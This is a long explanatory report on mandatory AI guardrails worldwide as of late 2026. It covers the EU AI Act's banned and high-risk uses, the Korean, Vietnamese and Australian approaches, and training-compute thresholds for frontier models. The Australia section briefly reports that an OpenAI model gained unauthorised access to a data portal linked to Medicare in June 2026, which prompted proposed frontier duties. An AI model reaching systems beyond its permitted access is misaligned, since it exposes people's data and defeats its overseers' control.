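# Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI: the conditions governments set on AI development

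## What counts as a guardrail, and which governments have set them

In policy, a guardrail is a condition a government places on how artificial intelligence (AI) is developed, sold or used. It may be a duty to test a system before selling it, to assess its risks, to tell people they are dealing with a machine, or to report accidents. In some countries, a company must register with the authorities before it launches a service. Software engineers also use the word for filters that stop a chatbot from answering certain requests. Companies build these filters, though a government may require them.

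Most guardrails concern high-risk AI, meaning AI whose use can seriously harm health, safety or rights. The exact definition depends on the law, and Korean law uses the term "high-impact". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the European Union law of that name, gives examples including software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs, denies loans based on a credit score, or assists a surgical robot. Newer rules concern general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can adapt to many purposes. The most capable of these at any time are called frontier models.

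Governments began with principles. Australia published its AI Ethics Principles in 2019, and in November 2023 it joined the EU and 27 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, a statement that AI should be safe and responsible. The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI statute, came into force in 2024. South Korea and Vietnam followed with broad laws in 2026.

### The basic distinctions

AI rules can be binding, meaning that authorities can penalize those who break them, or voluntary. The EU's AI Act binds companies, while the AI Pact, which the European Commission runs alongside it, only invites them to meet the Act's main duties.

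Even a binding rule may have no practical effect yet. Brazil's AI bill is still only a proposal. The EU has enacted duties for high-risk systems, but they don't apply until late 2027 (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). South Korea's AI Basic Act already applies, but the government has suspended fines under it until January 2027. In December 2026, employers asked for a longer suspension, saying the detailed criteria were still unsettled (Kim Si-so, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). A headline about a "new AI law" can therefore refer to a rule that is proposed, enacted, applicable or enforced.

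Preventive (*ex ante*) rules apply before anyone is harmed, while liability (*ex post*) applies afterwards. Most countries use both for cars. An inspector checks the brakes before a model goes on sale, and a court awards damages after a crash. The dispute over AI is largely about how much checking to require beforehand.

The developer (the "provider" in EU law) designs, trains or substantially changes an AI system, and the deployer uses it. If a software firm builds a program that sorts CVs and a supermarket chain uses it to choose cashiers, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. The developer knows what went into the training data, while the deployer knows who is applying for the job, so a law that puts every duty on one of them requires things that only the other can do. Dividing the duties is hard in practice. Ten months after South Korea's act took effect, critics still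 complained that it was unclear who owed which duties, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

Finally, a government can regulate uses or models. If the same language model drafts birthday speeches and ranks job applicants, a rule on high-risk uses covers only the ranking, while a rule on models applies whatever people use the model for. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a paper of proposals released for public comment by the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes AI models from the AI systems built on them. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and the ChatGPT app as an example of a system.

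### From guidance to statute

Governments have six main instruments for setting these conditions. They are, roughly from weakest to strongest, guidance, pledges, government contracts, technical standards, decrees and statutes.

Guidance describes good practice and carries no penalty. Australia's 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard is guidance, although it is called a standard. A pledge is a company's public promise, often made at a government's request, and breaking it mainly damages the company's reputation. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made in 2024, are pledges.

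Government contract terms are binding, but only on companies that choose to sell to the government. In July 2025, a US executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to write those terms into their contracts.

A technical standard is a detailed specification written by a standards body, for instance of how to measure a system's accuracy. Nobody has to follow it until a law refers to it. EU law does this through harmonised standards. A developer who meets one is legally presumed to have met the matching duty in the AI Act. This section ranks such a standard above a contract because it applies to a whole market, although a contract binds its signatories more strictly.

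Vietnam regulates AI through both a statute passed by the legislature and a decree from the executive. The statute, number 134/2025/QH15 according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, sets out the duties. The June 2026 decree lists the systems subject to the heaviest duties. Ministers can revise such a list without going back to the legislature, which helps the rules keep up with a fast-changing technology but gives companies less certainty.

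The legal rank of a rule is a poor guide to how strict it is. Japan's 2025 AI law is a full statute but contains no penalties for companies. Chinese regulators impose binding requirements on training data, labels and the launch of public services, even though China has no single AI statute.

### Why the EU and US states belong here

The EU's AI Act applies directly as law in all 27 member states. According to Chee, enforcement is shared among the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and authorities that each member state designates.

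US states matter because the country has no comprehensive federal AI law, and several states have written their own. California's law matters beyond the state because many of the leading frontier developers have their headquarters there. State laws are binding but less secure than a national statute. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law in 2024, then repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one. The White House has threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with AI laws that it considers "onerous", and wants a light national standard that would override them.

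### Australia's case for acting before harm occurs

Australia's 2024 paper proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability, and explained why a government might want preventive rules. The guardrails never became law.

Australian companies that used AI already had to obey laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, medical devices and much else, so the department had to explain why those laws were not enough. Part of its answer was that harm from AI can spread across an economy before regulators react, because one system may make decisions for very large numbers of people and because generating content costs almost nothing. According to the paper, users uploaded almost 150,000 new deepfake pornography videos to the 40 most used sites in the first three quarters of 2023, more than in all earlier years combined.

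The department also argued that some harm would be beyond repair, though it wrote about catastrophe and timing rather than using the word "irreversible", as others do. It gave weaponisation as an example of catastrophic harm. It warned that, with the most capable general-purpose models, "it may be too late to apply preventative measures" once a harm becomes foreseeable. The paper also describes a smaller case, a fake recording in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote, which circulated two days before a general election in Slovakia. A court ruling months later could not have changed what voters heard.

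Suing is also difficult. Many existing laws assume that a person made the decision. Someone whom an AI system has treated unfairly may not know that a system was involved, and often cannot find out how it reached its result, which makes the case hard to prove. For some harms the law offers no direct remedy. The department did not want to wait for "lengthy, often costly" litigation to change industry practice. In one of its examples, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black American man, in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as a thief. He did not reach a settlement with the city of Detroit until June 2024.

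The department cited two precedents. Australian law already imposes safety duties on medicines before sale, and food safety and chemicals regulation uses the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act against a grave danger before the science is settled.

The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. The harms that the paper documents are mostly discrimination, fakery and fraud, and existing law can address many of them, if slowly. Catastrophic harm was a forecast in 2024, and the department conceded that the likelihood and severity of a loss of human control over AI remained unclear. The department also observed that a system may be harmless in one sector and dangerous in another. That is a reason for care, but it also means that a developer cannot test for every setting before sale, so the paper put duties on deployers as well.

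In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI developers and a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to let in independent evaluators, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. The government has not said when it will introduce the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

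### Where things stand in December 2026

The table shows the main instrument in each of fifteen jurisdictions. The entries for Japan, Canada, Taiwan, Kazakhstan and India are as of early 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Binding? | Date of application | Uses, models or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Yes | First bans February 2025; general-purpose models August 2025; high-risk uses from late 2027 | Both |
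| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes, with fines suspended until January 2027 | January 2026 | Both |
| China | Measures from several regulators; no single AI statute | Yes | Generative AI measures since August 2023 | Both, chiefly through public services |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | A statute, but without penalties for companies | September 2025 | Both, in general terms |
| Australia | Guidance; frontier law announced November 2026 | Not yet | None set | Models, as proposed |
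| United Kingdom | Existing regulators; voluntary model testing | No AI statute | None | Both |
| Canada | Voluntary code for generative AI | No; a proposed statute lapsed in January 2025 | Code since September 2023 | Mainly models |
| US federal government | White House policy framework; existing agencies | No comprehensive AI statute | None | No general rule on either |
| US states | State statutes, such as California's on frontier models and Colorado's on automated decisions | Yes | California January 2026; others vary | Both |
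| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, with a decree listing high-risk systems | Yes | Law March 2026; decree August 2026; existing systems have until 2027 | Mainly uses |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | On government agencies; no fines for companies | January 2026 | Mainly uses |
| Kazakhstan | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Yes | January 2026 | Mainly uses |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Not yet law | None set | Both, as proposed |
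| India | AI Governance Guidelines; labelling rules for synthetic media | Guidelines no, labelling rules yes | November 2025; February 2026 | Mainly uses |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks; rules for particular sectors | Frameworks no, sector rules yes | Frameworks since 2019 | Both |

The South Korean date matches Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), which marked the act's first six months in July.

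Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). Anyone who wants to put a high-risk system into use must first report its risk level to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements, and must continue to meet them while in use. Developers and operators must also maintain a risk management plan. A government decree lists 46 high-risk systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*: 31 concern transport, seven ethnicity and religion, three education, two healthcare, two banking and one litigation. They range from driverless vehicle controls to software that grants credit on its own. The list has no employment category and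 omits CV-sorting software, which the EU treats as high-risk.

The decree took effect on 15 August 2026. Education, healthcare and banking systems that were already running have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and other existing systems until 1 March 2027. Regulators can suspend a system in the meantime if they find a substantial risk of damage.

Kazakhstan's law, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed in November 2025, also sorts systems by risk and bans some, including those that manipulate people's behaviour. Taiwan's AI Basic Act is lighter. It sets out principles and directs ministries to develop risk categories and rules for their own fields, so companies' obligations depend on later regulations. Singapore has no general AI statute and, as Chee describes it, combines voluntary frameworks with binding rules in particular sectors.

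Brazil has come close to passing an AI statute. The Senate unanimously approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Leaders there agreed to hold a plenary vote on 27 May 2026, but it did not take place that day. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, and the bill was still in the Chamber in early November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The bill would impose risk-based duties and require developers to pay copyright holders. Companies in Brazil already face some AI rules while the bill is pending. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*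 (2026) describes strict requirements from the electoral court that took effect immediately for the 2026 campaign.

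## Deciding which uses of AI are high-risk

A law that regulates only high-risk AI has to define which systems are high-risk. The definition matters to companies because the developer of a high-risk system has to test, document and monitor it, while a competitor whose system falls just outside the definition has far fewer obligations. Governments have taken two approaches. The EU and South Korea list particular uses, as Canada's lapsed bill did. Australia proposed in 2024 that organisations assess their own systems against a set of principles.

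### Uses that the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI, so nobody has to decide whether they are high-risk. The European Commission counts nine banned practices, and eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. Four of those eight cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The other four concern faces and bodies. Developers may not scrape the internet or CCTV footage indiscriminately to build face databases, employers and schools may not use software to read emotions, nobody may use biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and police may not use biometrics to identify people in public places in real time.

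The ninth ban began to apply in December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. The usual example is a "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. EU legislators added the ban through the AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that also postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

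The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that several bans have exceptions, and that a system allowed under an exception is usually classed as high-risk. Software that reads emotions is illegal in an office but legal and high-risk in a shop, or in an office if it serves a medical or safety purpose. Police may use real-time identification to look for missing persons and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious cases, and the system they use is then high-risk.

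The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the most detailed official account of which AI uses the EU treats as high-risk.

### The EU's two routes to high-risk status

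A system that the Act permits can be high-risk by way of Annex I or Annex III.

Annex I concerns products that EU safety law already covers. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives lifts, toys and vehicles as examples. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the existing law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that keeps a lift's doors from closing on a passenger could therefore be high-risk.

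Annex III covers stand-alone systems in eight areas. It does not take in everything within an area, only the uses that it names.

| Area in Annex III | Uses that count as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, reading their emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
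| Education and training | Deciding admissions, marking work, assessing which level of education suits a student, detecting forbidden behaviour |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people, managing and evaluating workers |
| Essential services | Deciding who receives public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim, profiling during investigations |
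| Migration and borders | Lie detection, assessing the risk that a traveller poses, helping to examine asylum and visa applications, identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges, influencing elections and referendums |

The wording of each entry determines which systems it covers. The credit entry applies to natural persons, so it does not cover software that rates companies from their balance sheets. The law enforcement entries apply to the authorities and those acting on their behalf, so they do not cover an accounting firm that runs a money-laundering detector to meet its own legal duties.

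Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the developer describes in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. The developer must decide whether the system is high-risk before it goes on sale. The European Commission warns that a developer cannot avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them. Similarly, if a company presents a general-purpose system such as a chatbot as suitable for practically anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This is one of the draft's more ambitious readings of the Act, and it could classify a great many products as high-risk.

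The Commission can add, change or remove uses in Annex III through delegated acts, which are secondary rules it adopts under powers in the Act. It must review the list every year. The duties linked to Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 and those linked to Annex I from 2 August 2028.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets developers exempt some Annex III systems, because a list that names "recruitment" would otherwise cover software that books interview rooms. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the matter, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not apply to Annex I products.

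The European Commission reads the four conditions narrowly and asks in each case whether the system materially influences the decision. An immigration office could use exempt software to scan visa files, sort the pages into folders marked "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. The software would lose its exemption if it labelled some documents more useful than others or commented on an applicant's credibility. Software that looks up the relevant legal provisions for a benefits office counts as preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome in a particular case does not. A developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules. If the modules' joint output influences the decision, they count as one system, and the Commission's draft applies this to linked AI agents too.

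A system in an Annex III use that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets any of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height need not count, since it involves no prediction or judgement. The draft gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. If the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and cannot be exempt. Many Annex III uses consist of evaluating people, so this rule makes most of the important systems ineligible for the exemption.

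Developers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Before the system goes on sale, they must write down their reasons and register it in a public EU database. Market surveillance authorities can demand the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a developer who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### South Korea's list and its second test

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines high-impact AI by naming ten areas in Article 2:

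- energy supply
- drinking water
- healthcare services
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests
- hiring, loan screening and other judgements that greatly affect an individual's rights and duties
- transport
- decisions by public bodies, such as who qualifies for a public service
- the assessment of pupils from preschool to secondary school

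The government can add others by decree.

Under the science ministry's guidelines, a system is high-risk only if it operates in a listed area and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights, according to Andrew Eichen, who analysed the act for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A business checks the area first, then assesses the possible effects using criteria that differ by sector. For decisions about individuals, these include whether the decision changes someone's rights in a major way and whether the person could recover from the harm. For medical devices, the outcome depends on the device's class under a separate law on digital medical products. The business has to carry out and document the assessment before it deploys the system.

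In many sectors, whether a system counts as high-impact depends heavily on human review. It generally does not if someone with proper authority examines the system's output in substance and makes the final decision, but it probably does if the reviewer mostly approves what the software suggests. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission holds that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, and that it matters to the exemption only as evidence that the software's task is minor. EU rules require human oversight because a system is high-risk, so a developer cannot offer that oversight as a reason the system is not high-risk.

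A Korean firm that is still unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether its system is high-impact. The answer is only administrative guidance, and a court may disagree with it, but it is still useful because the same ministry enforces the act. The guidelines are not binding either, and Eichen expects them to change.

### Australia's six principles

The Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed no list. An organisation would decide whether its use of AI was high-risk by considering the risk of:

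1. unjustified harm to a person's human rights, as Australian law and Australia's international obligations define them
2. harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
3. adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance
4. harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
5. harm to the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law

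The sixth principle is the severity and extent of those harms. It covers how many people a system could harm, which groups would suffer most, how likely the harm is, and how well the organisation has guarded against it.

Australia has no federal charter of rights, so the department had to draw the first principle from discrimination statutes and treaties. The word "unjustified" allows interference that serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it, for example in protecting public safety. To illustrate the second principle, the department described an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led doctors to undertreat them. Most of the EU's list concerns effects on individuals and has no counterpart to the fifth principle, which would cover a badly designed system for granting environmental approvals.

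The department preferred principles because a list may accidentally cover harmless uses, and because principles can accommodate sudden advances in the technology. It also thought its principles were close enough to EU and Canadian law to spare exporters much trouble. But its preference was tentative. It asked the public whether a list would be better, and left open writing one into a statute with exemptions like those in Article 6(3).

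In its October 2024 submission to the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney supported using principles to decide which uses of AI are high-risk, but had many criticisms of the draft. Its co-director, Edward Santow, also sat on the expert group that advised the government. The institute's main complaint was that the draft never defined "risk" or explained how to weigh one harm against another. It wanted a matrix of factors, grounded in international human rights law, that also included a system's benefits. It also objected that the first principle implied any right can be limited for a good enough reason, although freedom from torture and slavery cannot. It said the second principle left "health" and "safety" undefined and omitted financial loss, and the third singled out defamation for no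 apparent reason.

### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm sells a program that scores job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description, then shows the recruiter the top five. The recruiter may ignore the ranking.

The program is high-risk in the EU. The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples, describes a nearly identical product and places it under the recruitment entry in Annex III. The program is still high-risk even though the recruiter can overrule it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could push women or disabled applicants down the list. It would not qualify for the exemption in any case, because it evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling.

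Some related products are exempt, including software that schedules interviews, checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar, or only puts the contents of CVs into a searchable database. A program that ranks vacancies for the applicant's own use falls outside the recruitment entry because the employer has no control over it. However, according to the European Commission, an employer who turns a general-purpose system that is not high-risk into an applicant-ranking tool can take on the developer's duties.

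Korean law names hiring, so the program meets the first part of the test. The second part depends on how the customer uses it. The program is probably not high-impact if a recruiter reads the applications and forms an independent view, but it probably is if the company interviews whichever five names appear on the screen. The same program could be high-impact at one company and not at another, and the developer may not know which companies fall into which group.

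Australia's department reached the same conclusion as the EU in a different way. It considered a CV scanner that decides whether someone suits a job to be high-risk because the scanner can affect a person's access to work and can discriminate against whole groups. It had in mind an earlier résumé-reading program that systematically disadvantaged women who applied for jobs as software engineers. Because the department's example was a scanner that makes the decision, an organisation whose software only ranks applicants would have to work out for itself whether the difference mattered.

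### Shift rosters and face recognition

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources chose some cases because they lie near the boundary between high-risk and other uses, such as software that draws up shift rosters. The department thought this software could be high-risk, for instance if it ignored an employee's duty to care for a relative and so kept that person from working. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records would probably not be high-risk.

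The European Commission also has a rostering example, but it is high-risk for a different reason, because the system allocates work according to people's behaviour. It ranks shop and warehouse workers by punctuality, missed shifts, customer ratings and willingness to accept offers, then gives the best-ranked workers the most important shifts. Workers lower down may get fewer hours and less pay. A simpler program that fills shifts from a table of available hours, without using any data on behaviour, might fall outside the EU's list even though it could cause the same harm that worried the Australian department. In Korea, a firm would have to decide whether a roster is a judgement that greatly affects someone's rights, and it might well consult the ministry about this.

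Face recognition is easier to classify when it only confirms a person's identity. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not high-risk under the Australian principles. It is also excluded from the EU's list in Annex III, which, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, expressly leaves out systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

Face recognition in shops is harder to classify. Large Australian retailers had been trialling it to combat theft and antisocial behaviour, and the department would not call this use high-risk in general. Whether it was high-risk depended on what the shop did with the results, how much personal information it collected, and whether the results led to decisions with legal consequences.

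The EU's list is more definite. According to the European Commission, a system performs remote biometric identification if it aims to identify someone, works without their active involvement, and compares their biometric data with a reference database. A camera that checks every customer's face against pictures of known shoplifters meets all three conditions, so it would be high-risk. A camera that only detects whether a product has gone into a basket or a bag would not be, because it recognises objects, not people. Classifying the shop's system as high-risk would not make it lawful, since data protection law applies separately. Korea's list mentions biometric analysis only for criminal investigations and arrests, so a shop acting for itself appears to fall outside that entry.

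### Overreach, gaps and self-interest

A list of high-risk sectors can catch harmless uses. The Human Technology Institute's submission to the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the example of a program that manages a hospital's stationery and becomes high-risk simply because it runs in a hospital. The EU's list would not catch that program, because it names uses and ordering stationery is not among them. The Commission's own guidance contains better examples of overreach. Under that guidance, the recruitment entry covers a website that ranks self-employed workers to help people find a plumber or a cleaner, as well as software that targets job advertisements on social media by age or education. Both can affect someone's livelihood, but few people would put them in the same category as lie detectors used at the border, which are also on the list.

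The institute also gave the example of a supermarket system that matches customers' faces to their social media profiles, a dangerous use that it said a list would miss. The EU's list would probably cover this use too, under its biometrics entry. But lists can have gaps, and Vietnam's omits hiring software. The EU can fill gaps in its list at its annual review, though only after someone has noticed them. Principles don't have gaps of this kind, but they protect people only if the organisation applying them foresees the harm.

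The EU's list provides more legal certainty in ordinary cases than in borderline ones. The maker of an applicant-ranking program can find its product described in an official example, but the Commission needed almost 150 pages of draft guidance to explain the eight areas of Annex III and their exemption. The Australian principles would have been harder to apply, since two careful firms could weigh the same six factors and disagree about whether a use is high-risk. Korea's second step makes the outcome less certain than a list alone would, but fewer uses are wrongly classed as high-risk.

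Under every method, the company makes the first assessment, and it saves money if it finds its own product low-risk. The EU has the strongest safeguards against this, with written reasons, a public register and fines, but a developer who decides that its product falls outside Annex III altogether has nothing to register. Under the Korean rules, a company may be tempted to appoint a reviewer, call the review substantive and treat the system as not high-impact. A regulator would have to watch the reviewer at work to find out whether the review was substantive. The Human Technology Institute feared that lists would tempt companies to misdescribe where they use their systems, but vague principles leave at least as much room for misdescription. The institute expected even conscientious firms to make mistakes, so it proposed that a regulator or other independent body be able to confirm or change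 a company's assessment, usually at the company's request and perhaps compulsorily for AI in weapons.

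## Deciding which models are powerful enough to regulate

A list of high-risk uses works badly for a general-purpose model, because the model has no particular use until someone builds on it. Its developer may sell access to a bank, a school and a game studio without learning how each uses it. Such a list also leaves out some dangers. Annex III of the AI Act covers software that ranks job applicants, but it has no entry for a model that helps a criminal break into a computer network. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by risk, and the Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter that sorts general-purpose models by capability.

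Capability is hard to define in a statute. Test results exist only once a developer has trained the model, and they depend on the choice of tests. Lawmakers have therefore turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, an explainer from the US think tank Third Way, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Compute can stand in for capability because the two tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, finds that training compute correlates with scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do.

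### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training data). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The computer performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, when the model predicts the next token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

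Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. To pass 10^26 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

The 70-billion-parameter model crosses only the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 training operations, which the EU treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The 400-billion-parameter model also crosses 10^25, above which the EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". Only the largest of the three reaches 10^26, the threshold in South Korea and California.

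For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same data, less than the 70-billion-parameter model.

### The thresholds and the tests beside them

The EU's 10^23 threshold comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. It applies to models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission chose it as roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it, and that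 a versatile model can be general-purpose even below the threshold.

The AI Act itself sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing it, or of learning that a model will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

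The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel (Prighter, *Chapter 5*). After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons (European Commission, *Article 52*). The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

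South Korea applies three conditions together, as Eichen explains. A system must have been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, represent the state of the art, and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. A model could apparently drop out of the category as newer ones overtake it. The extra conditions also make it less certain which models qualify. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports complaints that the standard for "high-performance" AI is unclear and should depend more on risk and performance.

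California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That figure first appeared in a 2023 US executive order, which has since been rescinded. According to *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026), every developer of such a model has some duties, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have more. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

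New York's RAISE Act originally covered models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million in compute, along with models distilled from them. In March 2026 the state replaced this definition with California's wording, as Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives use the same threshold.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
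|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23, indicative | Can perform a wide range of tasks | Applies |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25, presumed | Developer may rebut; Commission may designate models below the line | Applies |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | State of the art, with potential for wide impact | Applies; fines suspended |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Applies |
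| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | As in California | Enacted; applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | As in California | Enacted |
| Michigan, HB 4668 | None | Over $5 million in compute for the model and over $100 million across the developer's models in the past year | Proposed |

Michigan's bill sets its threshold by spending instead of computing operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, suggests that the bill's sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with a reported training cost of only $6 million. The real cost, including the experiments that led up to the model, seems to have been much higher.

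### How many models cross each line

At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP of training compute by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A separate Epoch AI review from mid-2025 identified 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 in Epoch's data (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That makes about 18 above the EU's threshold of 10^25, fewer than the 33 identified a year earlier, even though the number of models trained can only have grown. This is probably because the earlier review included models whose compute Epoch could only guess at.

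Much of the counting relies on rough estimates, because many developers do not publish how much compute they used. Where Epoch AI lacks details of a model's training, it infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. One Llama 3 model was trained with 6.3 × 10^24, but the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. GPT-4.5 was below the Californian threshold in the 2025 review, at 6.4 × 10^25, but is above it in the 2026 count.

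Epoch's median projection was about ten notable AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80) and over 200 by 2030. Only three were known in May 2026, well short of the projection. Secrecy may explain some of the gap, but developers may also have found better ways to use their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy investment in more efficient training methods. Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

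### Compute that the thresholds miss

The formula measures pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. The AI Act counts "cumulative" training compute, which should include these later stages, but it is not always clear which operations count, such as when a developer abandons a failed run or uses one model to write training data for another. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities could become loopholes. They propose seven accounting principles meant to limit gaming without discouraging safety work.

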